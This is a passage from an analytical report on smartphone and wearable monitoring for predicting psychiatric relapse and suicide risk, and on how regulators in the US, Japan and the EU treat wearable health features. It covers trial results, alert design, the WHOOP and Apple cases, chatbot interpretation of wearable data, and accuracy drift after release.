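Later work has not solved the accuracy problem. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, a systematic review, found that several other models tested on CrossCheck data beat chance, but none was very accurate. *Relapse prediction using wearable data through convolutional autoencoders and clustering* (2025) applied a similar method to data from watches worn by ten patients, who were followed for two and a half years, and reached an AUC of 0.633. Data recorded during sleep were the most informative.

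### Forecasting how a patient will feel

Relapses are too rare to give a model many examples, so some researchers predict daily symptoms instead. Jean, Guay Hottin and Orban (2025), in *Forecasting mental states in schizophrenia using digital phenotyping data*, used passive data from the CrossCheck phones to forecast patients' answers to a ten-question survey, which asked, for example, whether they felt calm, felt depressed or were bothered by voices. The 62 patients had completed the survey 6,364 times. Each forecast used three days of sensor data and was for the same day, the next day or one week later.

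For yes-or-no predictions, the models' median balanced accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for chance. Of the 60 yes-or-no models, 58 significantly beat a baseline that drew answers at random from the earlier surveys. The team did not examine which sensors, such as the microphone or GPS, improved the predictions.

The models' median accuracy barely fell, from 66% for same-day forecasts to 65% for the next week. This could mean that behaviour gives a week's notice of symptoms, or that the models had learned which patients usually feel bad. The team trained the models on each patient's earlier surveys and tested them on the last seven, so every test patient was also in the training data. Symptoms that a patient always has, such as hearing voices, are as easy to predict a week ahead as on the same day. Comparing the models with each patient's own usual answer would help to separate these explanations,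 but the study's baseline did not account for which patient was answering.

The models did worst on the symptoms that matter most for psychosis. Patients answered "not at all" to the questions about voices, visions and fear of harm 76% to 81% of the time. If a model for voices had a sensitivity and specificity of 66%, which is generous, and patients reported voices in 20% of surveys, only about a third of its positive forecasts would be right. Jean and colleagues say their forecasts are not accurate enough for clinical use.

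Ricci and colleagues similarly describe the whole field as being in "methodological infancy". They searched five databases up to March 2026 for studies of possible relapse markers, including blood tests and brain recordings. Only two of the 21 included studies used phones or watches. One was Adler and colleagues' study, and the other was Garyfalli and colleagues' watch study in Athens, which did not predict relapse at all.

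### Trials in which someone answered

Even a weak warning could help if the response to it were good enough. Danish researchers led by Maria Faurholt-Jepsen have tested this in a series of randomised trials, mostly in bipolar disorder, in which depression alternates with mania. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used in the MONARCA and RADMIS trials. Patients rated their mood, sleep and other items on a phone every day, while the phone collected passive data, which in later versions included phone use, steps and location. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

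| Trial | Patients | Length | Main result | Other findings in the monitored group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 with bipolar disorder | 6 months | No overall effect on symptoms | More persistent depressive symptoms, fewer manic ones |
| MONARCA II | 129 with bipolar disorder | 9 months | No effect on depressive or manic symptoms | More depressive episodes, fewer manic ones; better quality of life, less stress |
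| RADMIS, bipolar | 98 recently discharged from hospital | 6 months | No effect on readmissions | More manic symptoms; less stress and rumination |
| RADMIS, depression | 120 recently discharged from hospital | 6 months | No effect on readmissions | Better self-reported recovery |

The clearest evidence on the possible harm comes from MONARCA II, reported in *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019). Depression scores were 0.61 points higher with monitoring, with a 95% interval from 0.77 points lower to 2.00 points higher, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest worsening is possible. The higher risk of depressive episodes came from a secondary analysis, which is more likely to produce chance findings, but it deserves attention because MONARCA I had results in the same direction.

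One explanation is that rating a low mood every day keeps a patient's attention on it. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions*, the RADMIS protocol, raised this possibility and called for ways to reduce depressive rumination. But in the bipolar RADMIS trial, monitored patients reported less rumination than the control group. They also had more manic symptoms, the reverse of the result in both MONARCA trials. The comparison of symptoms is not very reliable, though, because 53% of the control group dropped out, compared with 22% of the monitored group. Purely passive monitoring might avoid the problem with daily ratings, but these trials can't show that because every monitored patient also rated their mood.

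A newer trial tested clinicians' feedback separately from monitoring. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (2026), Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues divided 201 patients who had had bipolar disorder for at least two years into three groups. One group used an app with elements of cognitive behavioural therapy and received feedback from clinicians, another used the same app without feedback, and the third only recorded their mood. After six months, there was no difference in how much mood fluctuated (difference 0, interval −0.16 to 0.16) or in any other patient-reported outcome. Clinicians' feedback thus brought no measurable benefit, though the trial did not measure whether a timely warning prevents an episode.

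Astill Wright and colleagues pooled five bipolar trials, including two that used no passive data, and found no clear effect on depression or mania. They note that the interventions combined monitoring with nurses' calls, coaching or planning for early warning signs, so no trial tested monitoring alone. The trials may also have missed some harms. Only one of the three depression trials they reviewed reported adverse effects, including three participants who found the monitoring stressful.

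### Designing the response

The German SBAA-BD trial was designed to test alerts based on passive smartphone data, without daily mood ratings. Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD) including a predicting system*, planned to monitor 120 patients with bipolar disorder for 18 months. An app would record the same data in both groups, but psychiatrists would receive alerts for only one group. Recruitment began in January 2017. As of early December 2026, no results appear to be public.

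The app tracks eight measures, including distance travelled, steps, outgoing calls and screen time, and records each patient's usual range during four stable weeks. An alarm goes off when at least two measures fall in the lowest or highest fifth of that range for three days in a row, each in a consistent direction.

This rule's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how much a patient's habits carry over from one day to the next. If every day and every measure were independent, a stable patient would meet the rule on about 0.7% of days, or two or three times a year. If a measure in its highest or lowest fifth had a 50% chance of being there again the next day, instead of 20%, the patient would meet the rule on about 19% of days, or 68 days a year, although many of those days would belong to the same alarm. Measures that rise and fall together, such as steps and distance, would also change the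 figure. A clinic should therefore test such a rule on stable patients, without sending alerts, before anyone has to respond to its alarms.

The protocol also adjusts the system's thresholds, raising them by 5% if the psychiatrist finds no episode and no outside explanation, and lowering them by 10% if the system misses an episode. However, a psychiatrist may rate an alarm as false because the episode is still too mild to recognise, which would make the system less sensitive just as the patient gets worse.

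The table sets out the trial's response and what an ordinary clinic would still have to settle:

| Decision | SBAA-BD | What a clinic should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | The study centre, by email; the patient's psychiatrist acts on it | A named deputy for holidays and sick leave |
| How quickly | No stated limit | A deadline, such as the next working day, and a record of whether staff meet it |
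| First step | The psychiatrist contacts the patient and looks for an explanation | Open questions first, then sleep, medication and safety |
| Nights and weekends | A server checks the data once every 24 hours; the protocol describes no night cover | A plain statement to patients that nobody watches the data live, and a number to call |
| What the patient agrees to | Consent to monitoring; the patient can pause it or withdraw | Whom staff may contact if the patient doesn't answer, and what staff may tell them |
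| A silent phone | An email to the centre after 24 hours without activity | A fixed order of steps, starting with a message to the patient |

Delays add up. If a patient's behaviour changes on Wednesday, the third unusual day is Friday. The server detects this on Saturday, and a psychiatrist who works weekdays reads the email on Monday, five days after the change began. That delay may be acceptable for a depression that develops over weeks, but it is long for mania, in which a patient can spend their savings in a weekend.

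The call can also reveal that a patient has stopped taking medication. Ricci and colleagues cite evidence that stopping medication is the strongest clinical predictor of relapse, and that continued treatment lowers the risk by about 60% to 70%. A nurse who learns that a patient ran out of tablets or stopped taking them because of side effects can help that day, whether or not the lapse was related to the anomaly.

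Patients should agree to the plan while they are well. Astill Wright and colleagues warn that monitoring may harm people whose illness involves paranoia, or whose partners have used monitoring to control them. An unexpected call about their phone data could seem like proof to someone who already believes they are being watched. The agreement should say who will call, what they can see and how the patient can pause monitoring. It should also say what happens if a pause lasts for weeks. The pause in SBAA-BD was intended for holidays and physical illness, but a patient who is becoming unwell might use it too.

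A phone may stop sending data because the patient is ill or because the battery is flat. In CrossCheck, the median patient had no data for about a quarter of hours, and the share was similar in those who relapsed (26%) and those who didn't (27%). Adler and colleagues thought missing data might be a sign of withdrawal before a relapse, so one of their model's inputs was the share of each hour's features that they had filled in because the data were missing. Even so, the days the model flagged had fewer missing hours than other days. A clinic that wants to respond to missing data needs a separate rule, and should treat it as a reason to send a message, not as evidence of relapse.

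### Suicide risk

A sign of suicide risk needs a different route from a warning of relapse, because a reply on Monday could come too late. The studies described here offer little guidance on this. Adler and colleagues counted clinically relevant suicidal thoughts and self-injury as relapses, together with hospital admissions, violence and marked increases in care. The model's sensitivity across all these events doesn't show how well it detects suicide risk, and 25 relapses are too few to estimate that separately. The team also analysed the data after collecting it, so nobody had to decide how to respond to an alert. SBAA-BD sends its alarms by email, which suits a developing mood episode but not an emergency.

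Suicide attempts are also much rarer than relapses, so even a good model's alerts would mostly be false alarms. Suppose a service monitors 10,000 patients and five of them attempt suicide in one week. A model with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag four of the five, along with about 500 others, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. A stricter threshold with 40% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would reduce the false alarms to about 50 but miss three of the five.

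Both kinds of error can do serious harm. When the system misses a case, the lack of a warning may have made staff or relatives less watchful. A false alarm may send police to the home of someone who was asleep, or lead to a hospital assessment that the patient didn't want. The patient may then switch off the app and become less willing to tell a clinician about suicidal thoughts. If a police visit seriously harmed even one patient in 100, the 500 needless visits in the first example would harm five people a week, more than the four whose attempts the model correctly predicted.

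A passive signal alone can therefore justify a prompt call from someone trained to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, but not sending the police. If the patient reports an intention to act, the service should follow its usual emergency procedure, because that statement is much stronger evidence than any change in sleep or movement. If nobody answers, staff can call the people the patient has named before considering a visit, unless they have other reasons to fear immediate danger. A service that can't make these calls at night shouldn't present its monitoring as protection against suicide.

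Trials should count unwanted police contacts, involuntary assessments, patients who leave after an alert, and suicide attempts that occur without an alert. Otherwise a trial could report fewer admissions but miss the alerts' effects on everyone else.

### Call now or wait for better evidence

The argument for using relapse warnings today is that a conversation takes little time or effort. If 14% of monthly alerts are correct, staff make about six unnecessary calls for each patient who is heading for a relapse. Many clinicians would accept that for a friendly ten-minute call, and some of the patients called unnecessarily might welcome it. The same accuracy would be far too low to justify changing medication or admitting a patient, so an alert should never trigger either without an assessment.

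The calls take staff time, though. In the earlier example of a weekly relapse model, a clinic with 100 patients received 274 alerts a year. A 15-minute call for each would take about 69 hours in total, which the clinic could instead spend on patients who have missed appointments or asked for help.

People who would rather wait can cite the trials, in which regular contact prompted by monitoring did not reduce symptoms or readmissions. Marano, Acanfora and colleagues (2026), in *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*, don't regard digital phenotyping as a validated early-warning system for psychotic relapse. Ricci and colleagues say any relapse marker must be accurate enough for decisions about individuals, add value beyond routine assessment, be feasible in ordinary clinics and be shown to improve patients' outcomes when used. Passive sensing has not yet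 met the first of these conditions, and nobody has shown that it gives a clinic more information than a short symptom questionnaire on the same phone would.

On this evidence, waiting is better for routine care, but a clinic with time to make the calls could reasonably offer alerts as part of a trial. If the control group received no calls, any benefit might come simply from hearing from a nurse more often. Giving the control group the same number of calls at random times would show whether timing the calls by the alerts helps.

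## Regulatory claims and checks after release

In the United States, a company can often sell a health feature without showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any evidence that it works. Whether the company has to provide evidence depends largely on what it says the feature is for. Two watches could run the same algorithm, but one might be a medical device that the FDA has reviewed, while the other is a wellness product that nobody outside the company has tested.

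### Medical devices and wellness products

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) describes an exception Congress made in 2016 for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also sets out a broader policy of not enforcing the device rules for low-risk products intended only for wellness, so their makers don't have to submit evidence before sale.

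The FDA revised this policy in January 2026 to cover more wearable sensors. At a public briefing, FDA staff gave the example of a wrist-worn product that uses PPG and an accelerometer to report sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* also lists oxygen saturation, blood glucose and heart rate variability among the measures that can qualify. The sensor must not pierce the skin, so a glucose monitor with microneedles is not covered.

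| | Cleared medical device | Wellness product under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | The maker submits it and the FDA reviews it | The maker validates the values, but the FDA doesn't review the results before sale |
| Alerts | Can name the condition that the FDA cleared it to detect | Can suggest seeing a doctor, but can't name a disease or call a value abnormal |
| Claims | Limited to the cleared use | No claims of clinical accuracy or "medical grade" quality |
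| Reports of harm | The maker must report serious ones to the FDA | The FDA doesn't enforce reporting |

The policy requires makers to validate values that resemble clinical ones, but FDA staff said there are "no specific requirements for validation". A company can do the testing itself. The FDA encourages companies to publish the results and may ask for a summary if they don't.

"Validated" can therefore mean very little. A common standard for automatic blood pressure cuffs allows an average error of up to 5 mm Hg with a standard deviation of up to 8 mm Hg. Suppose each user calibrates a watch with a cuff, and the watch then reports that same value every day. If the calibration captures the user's usual pressure, and daily pressure varies around it with a standard deviation of 7 mm Hg, the watch meets both limits without measuring anything. A useful test would include people whose pressure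 has changed since calibration, for example after starting a new drug, and would check whether the watch's readings are more accurate than the calibration value.

Users can't tell much from the wording of an alert either. Doctors commonly define a fast resting heart rate as one above 100 beats a minute, and a wellness product may send a notification at that threshold as long as it doesn't show the number or name the condition. The FDA's sample message begins "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days." This reads much like a medical alert, but the maker need not have measured how often such messages are right.

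### The WHOOP dispute

WHOOP, which makes screenless fitness bands, sold a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The FDA objected in a warning letter dated July 14, 2025 (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, 2025). WHOOP argued that the feature was not meant to diagnose anything and that the exception for healthy-lifestyle software covered it.

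The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says. The feature showed the estimate on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange, and WHOOP's website advertised "medical-grade" insights. Disclaimers did not change the FDA's view, because it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

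The FDA also considered the feature too risky to qualify for the wellness policy. Falsely low readings from the band might reassure someone with hypertension. If a doctor then measured a high value, the normal readings at home might lead the doctor to blame nervousness in the clinic and delay treatment.

WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The company defended the feature's accuracy, which the FDA had not disputed. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and compared the results with clinical readings. That is about three sessions per member, so the training data would have contained much more information about differences between people than about changes within one person. Readers also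 can't tell from the size of the data set how large the errors were.

In September 2025, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, the FDA repeated that blood pressure devices could not be wellness products. Four months later it changed its policy, which Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) calls a departure from the agency's earlier position. In June 2026, the FDA closed the WHOOP case with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), stating that it would not enforce the device rules for the feature as WHOOP had modified it. The letter cites the new guidance and the changes to the product and its labelling.

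Neither letter is evidence about accuracy, because the FDA made no finding in 2025 or 2026 on whether the estimates were accurate. The new policy also does little to address the FDA's own argument about false reassurance. If users ignored the disclaimers in 2025, many will probably ignore the revised labels too. The argument for the new policy is that light rules let low-risk products reach people sooner, and some of them may learn that they need a proper measurement. Whether the benefit exceeds the harm depends on how large the errors are and what users do with the readings, and the policy does not require companies to publish data on either.

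### What Apple's clearance covers

The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension notification as "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, Viz HCM, which looks for signs of thickened heart muscle in hospital ECGs. The two products detect different diseases from different signals, and Viz HCM is for doctors rather than consumers. The FDA treated them as equivalent because both identify people who may have a specific condition and refer them for further tests. "Substantially equivalent" therefore doesn't mean that the watch is as accurate as Viz HCM, which had a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%.

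Apple had to supply technical tests and a clinical study of accuracy. It split its development data into four sets, with no person in more than one. It chose the threshold on the second set, checked progress on the third, and used the fourth only after finalising the model. The clinical study then tested the notifications on other people. This evidence is much stronger than the wellness policy requires, but it concerns accuracy, so clearance doesn't show that the notifications lower anyone's blood pressure.

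The label excludes several uses that a buyer might expect:

- The feature is not for people under 22, pregnant women or anyone already diagnosed with hypertension.
- It can't show whether a blood pressure drug is working.
- It can't replace a cuff for diagnosis or for keeping track of blood pressure.

Apple states in its user guide that the watch "is not a medical device". This is consistent with the clearance, because the FDA cleared the notification software and treats the watch as a general-purpose computer that runs it. A watch may therefore have one cleared feature alongside several wellness features that the clearance doesn't cover.

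Approval in one country can also rest on a study done in another. PMDA, the Japanese regulator, approved the notification using Apple's American study. After adjustment for other differences, sensitivity among non-Asian participants was 1.42 times that among Asian participants, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 2.35. PMDA saw no clinically significant difference by race, but the interval is wide enough that the watch could miss many more cases in Japan. As a condition of approval, Apple must work with medical societies to make sure users and doctors understand what the feature can do.

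In the European Union, the maker's stated purpose also decides whether software is a medical device, and software for general well-being is not. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body before it can carry the CE mark. The AI Act classes AI in devices that need this approval as high-risk and adds duties such as keeping records and checking the quality of training data. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed these duties until August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a CE mark on a wearable feature doesn't mean its maker has met them.

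### How users and doctors judge the data

Few buyers will know which rules apply to each number on their watch. Karow (2026), in *Too Much Trust?*, uses the term "accuracy perception gap" for the difference between how accurate people think wearables are and how accurate they are.

Buyers who look for a test of a product may not find one. University College Dublin's *How accurate are wearable fitness trackers?* reports that researchers had validated less than 5% of consumer wearables for the range of signals they claim to measure. Companies release new models every year, but a study can take more than 12 months from planning to publication, so its results often describe a model that the company has already replaced.

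Google's Health Guardian, a set of health features for its wearables, includes Blood Pressure Trends, a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust*, objects that Google promotes the feature as backed by clinical research, while the small print limits it to "general wellness and informational purposes". The sensitivity and specificity from Google's study in *Nature* would apply to this report only if the report uses the same algorithm and threshold as the study.

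Boxall also showed wearable data, including breathing rate and blood oxygen, to several doctors, nurses and paramedics during a month of appointments. They all said such devices weren't very reliable, and their own tests found nothing wrong. This is one person's experience. Dismissing every wearable measurement is also a mistake, since a watch ECG has far more evidence behind it than many wellness scores.

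Boxall reports that in a British poll of 2,000 adults, 60% had looked at data from their wearable device and not understood it. Only about half of the respondents wore a device, so the 60% presumably refers to those who did. More than 60% had searched online for an explanation, and 28% had asked a medical professional.

AMA's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables* reports on a 2026 survey of more than 2,200 physicians in six countries. Most saw at least some clinical benefit in wearable data, but no more than 6% in any country said the data were fully integrated into their clinical work. Physicians' concerns included accuracy, false alarms, liability and extra work.

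### Chatbots that interpret wearable records

Users who don't understand their data can now ask a chatbot. Google and Oura have built assistants into their health apps, and general chatbots can read records from other companies' devices. Boxall doubts these assistants help much, because they end up telling the user to see a doctor.

A chatbot can also give different answers about the same data. In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch records and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F, but his doctor disagreed and considered his risk of heart disease very low. When Fowler repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, so at least some of the grades had to be wrong. The test involved one man and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it doesn't measure how often current chatbots make such errors.

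Inconsistent answers matter more when people ask often, because false alarms add up over repeated questions as they do over repeated tests. A worried user may also keep asking until they get a reassuring answer, and then disregard a correct warning.

Developers can measure consistency by submitting the same record many times, with the question worded in different ways, and counting how often the advice changes. They need to test accuracy separately, on people whose condition is known, because a chatbot can consistently give wrong advice. Both results apply only to the model version tested.

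### Mindstrong

The American company Mindstrong offered mental health care and promoted the idea that how people type, tap and scroll on their phones could reveal changes in their condition. Its founder, Paul Dagum, published the best-known evidence in *Digital biomarkers of cognitive function* (2018). In that study, 27 people aged 18 to 34 took standard tests of memory and other mental abilities, and a model predicted their scores from seven days of phone use. The correlations were high but very uncertain because the sample was so small. With 27 people, a correlation of 0.8, for example, would have a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 0.91, and that does not account for the chance that some of the many features considered matched the scores by luck.

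The study also measured cognition at only one point in time. It did not test whether typing could warn of a depressive episode or a psychotic relapse, or whether patients did better when clinicians had the data. Testing those claims would have required following patients over time and then running a trial. Mindstrong was selling care years before anyone had published such evidence. It closed in 2023, which doesn't prove that typing patterns are useless, since companies also fail for commercial reasons.

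### Why accuracy changes after release

A model can pass every test before release and still become less accurate afterwards, partly because its inputs change. A company may fit a new optical sensor or update the software that turns the raw signal into heart rate. *Technical, Regulatory, Economic, and Trust Issues Preventing Successful Integration of Sensors* warns that researchers often can't tell when a company has changed its algorithm. For instance, if a device switched from assuming a 28-day menstrual cycle to assuming a 30-day one, its ovulation estimates would shift even though the women wearing it hadn't changed.

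In the earlier example of 1,000 adults, 300 of whom have undiagnosed hypertension, Apple's notification alerts 178 people, 70% of them correctly. If a new sensor raised every score by 0.3 standard deviations while everyone's blood pressure stayed the same, the software would alert 250 people, 64% of them correctly, under the same bell-curve assumption. False alarms would rise from 54 to 91.

The group of users also changes, partly because the product works. Suppose the 124 people whom the watch correctly alerted get a diagnosis and stop using the feature, as the label requires. Of the 876 who remain, 176 have hypertension that the watch has already missed once. If it now detects 15% of these cases and produces the same 54 false alarms, only 33% of alerts will be correct, down from 70%. This drop can happen even if the software works as well as before, because most of the cases that are easiest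 to detect have left the group.

Alerts also change the outcomes that the model predicts. Suppose a clinic gets 100 relapse warnings, and 20 of those patients would relapse if nobody acted. Nurses call all 100 and prevent half of the relapses. Because the calls worked, the records show 10 relapses after 100 warnings, and the positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 20% to 10%. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will underestimate the risk for patients with the same warning signs. To avoid this, they need to record what staff did after each alert. A trial that randomly withholds some alerts gives clearer evidence, but it is ethical only while nobody knows whether the alerts help.

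### What to track

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of users with enough data for a result, by device and user group | A software fault, or unwell users recording less |
| Alert rate | New alerts per 1,000 users with a result each month | A shifted sensor, different users or a real change in health |
| Share confirmed | Share of alerted people whose reference test shows the condition, with the number tested | More false alarms, or fewer undiagnosed cases left |
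| Calibration by group | Predicted and observed rates by age, sex, skin tone and device | An error in one group that the average hides |
| Harm reports | Missed cases, needless treatment and distress, with the number of users | A new fault, or easier reporting |

The alert rate gives the earliest warning because it can be measured without waiting for diagnoses. With 10,000 users and a usual rate of 17.8%, chance would rarely move the monthly rate by more than about 0.8 percentage points, so the sensor fault in the example above would be obvious within a month. With 200 users, chance could move the rate by more than five points, and a smaller fault could go unnoticed.

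The share of alerts confirmed as correct is harder to measure because many users don't report back. Suppose 1,000 users get an alert, 200 of them send in a week of cuff readings, and 140 of the 200 have hypertension. The company could report that 70% of alerts were correct. But if none of the other 800 had hypertension, the true figure would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 94%. The company can narrow this range by sending free cuffs to a random sample of alerted users and following up until nearly all have replied.

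The company can't tell from any of these results how many cases the product misses unless it also tests people who got no alert. If it sent cuffs to 500 of them and 105 had hypertension, it could estimate that 21% of unalerted users have the condition, plus or minus about 3.6 percentage points. It could then combine this with the results from alerted users to estimate the product's sensitivity in real use.

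Harm reports are the least complete measure. A user may complain about a false alarm, but someone who has a stroke after months without an alert may never connect the two. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially for wellness products.

### Updating a cleared model

Monitoring helps only if the maker can fix the problems it finds. A maker normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission in advance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. It can then release any change that follows the plan without another submission. The FDA approved such a plan together with Apple's hypertension notification.

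A plan for the faulty sensor might allow the company to adjust the threshold for new watches but not to extend the feature to people under 22. It might require a specificity of at least 90%, both overall and in people with dark skin, measured on people whose data the developers had never used. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety would need a new clearance, and selling the changed product without one would break the law.

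A company that keeps testing updates on the same people may eventually pass by luck, so it should limit the number of attempts and collect new test data regularly. It should also publish the version and release date with every accuracy figure, because a later update can make an old validation study irrelevant to the watch a customer is wearing.
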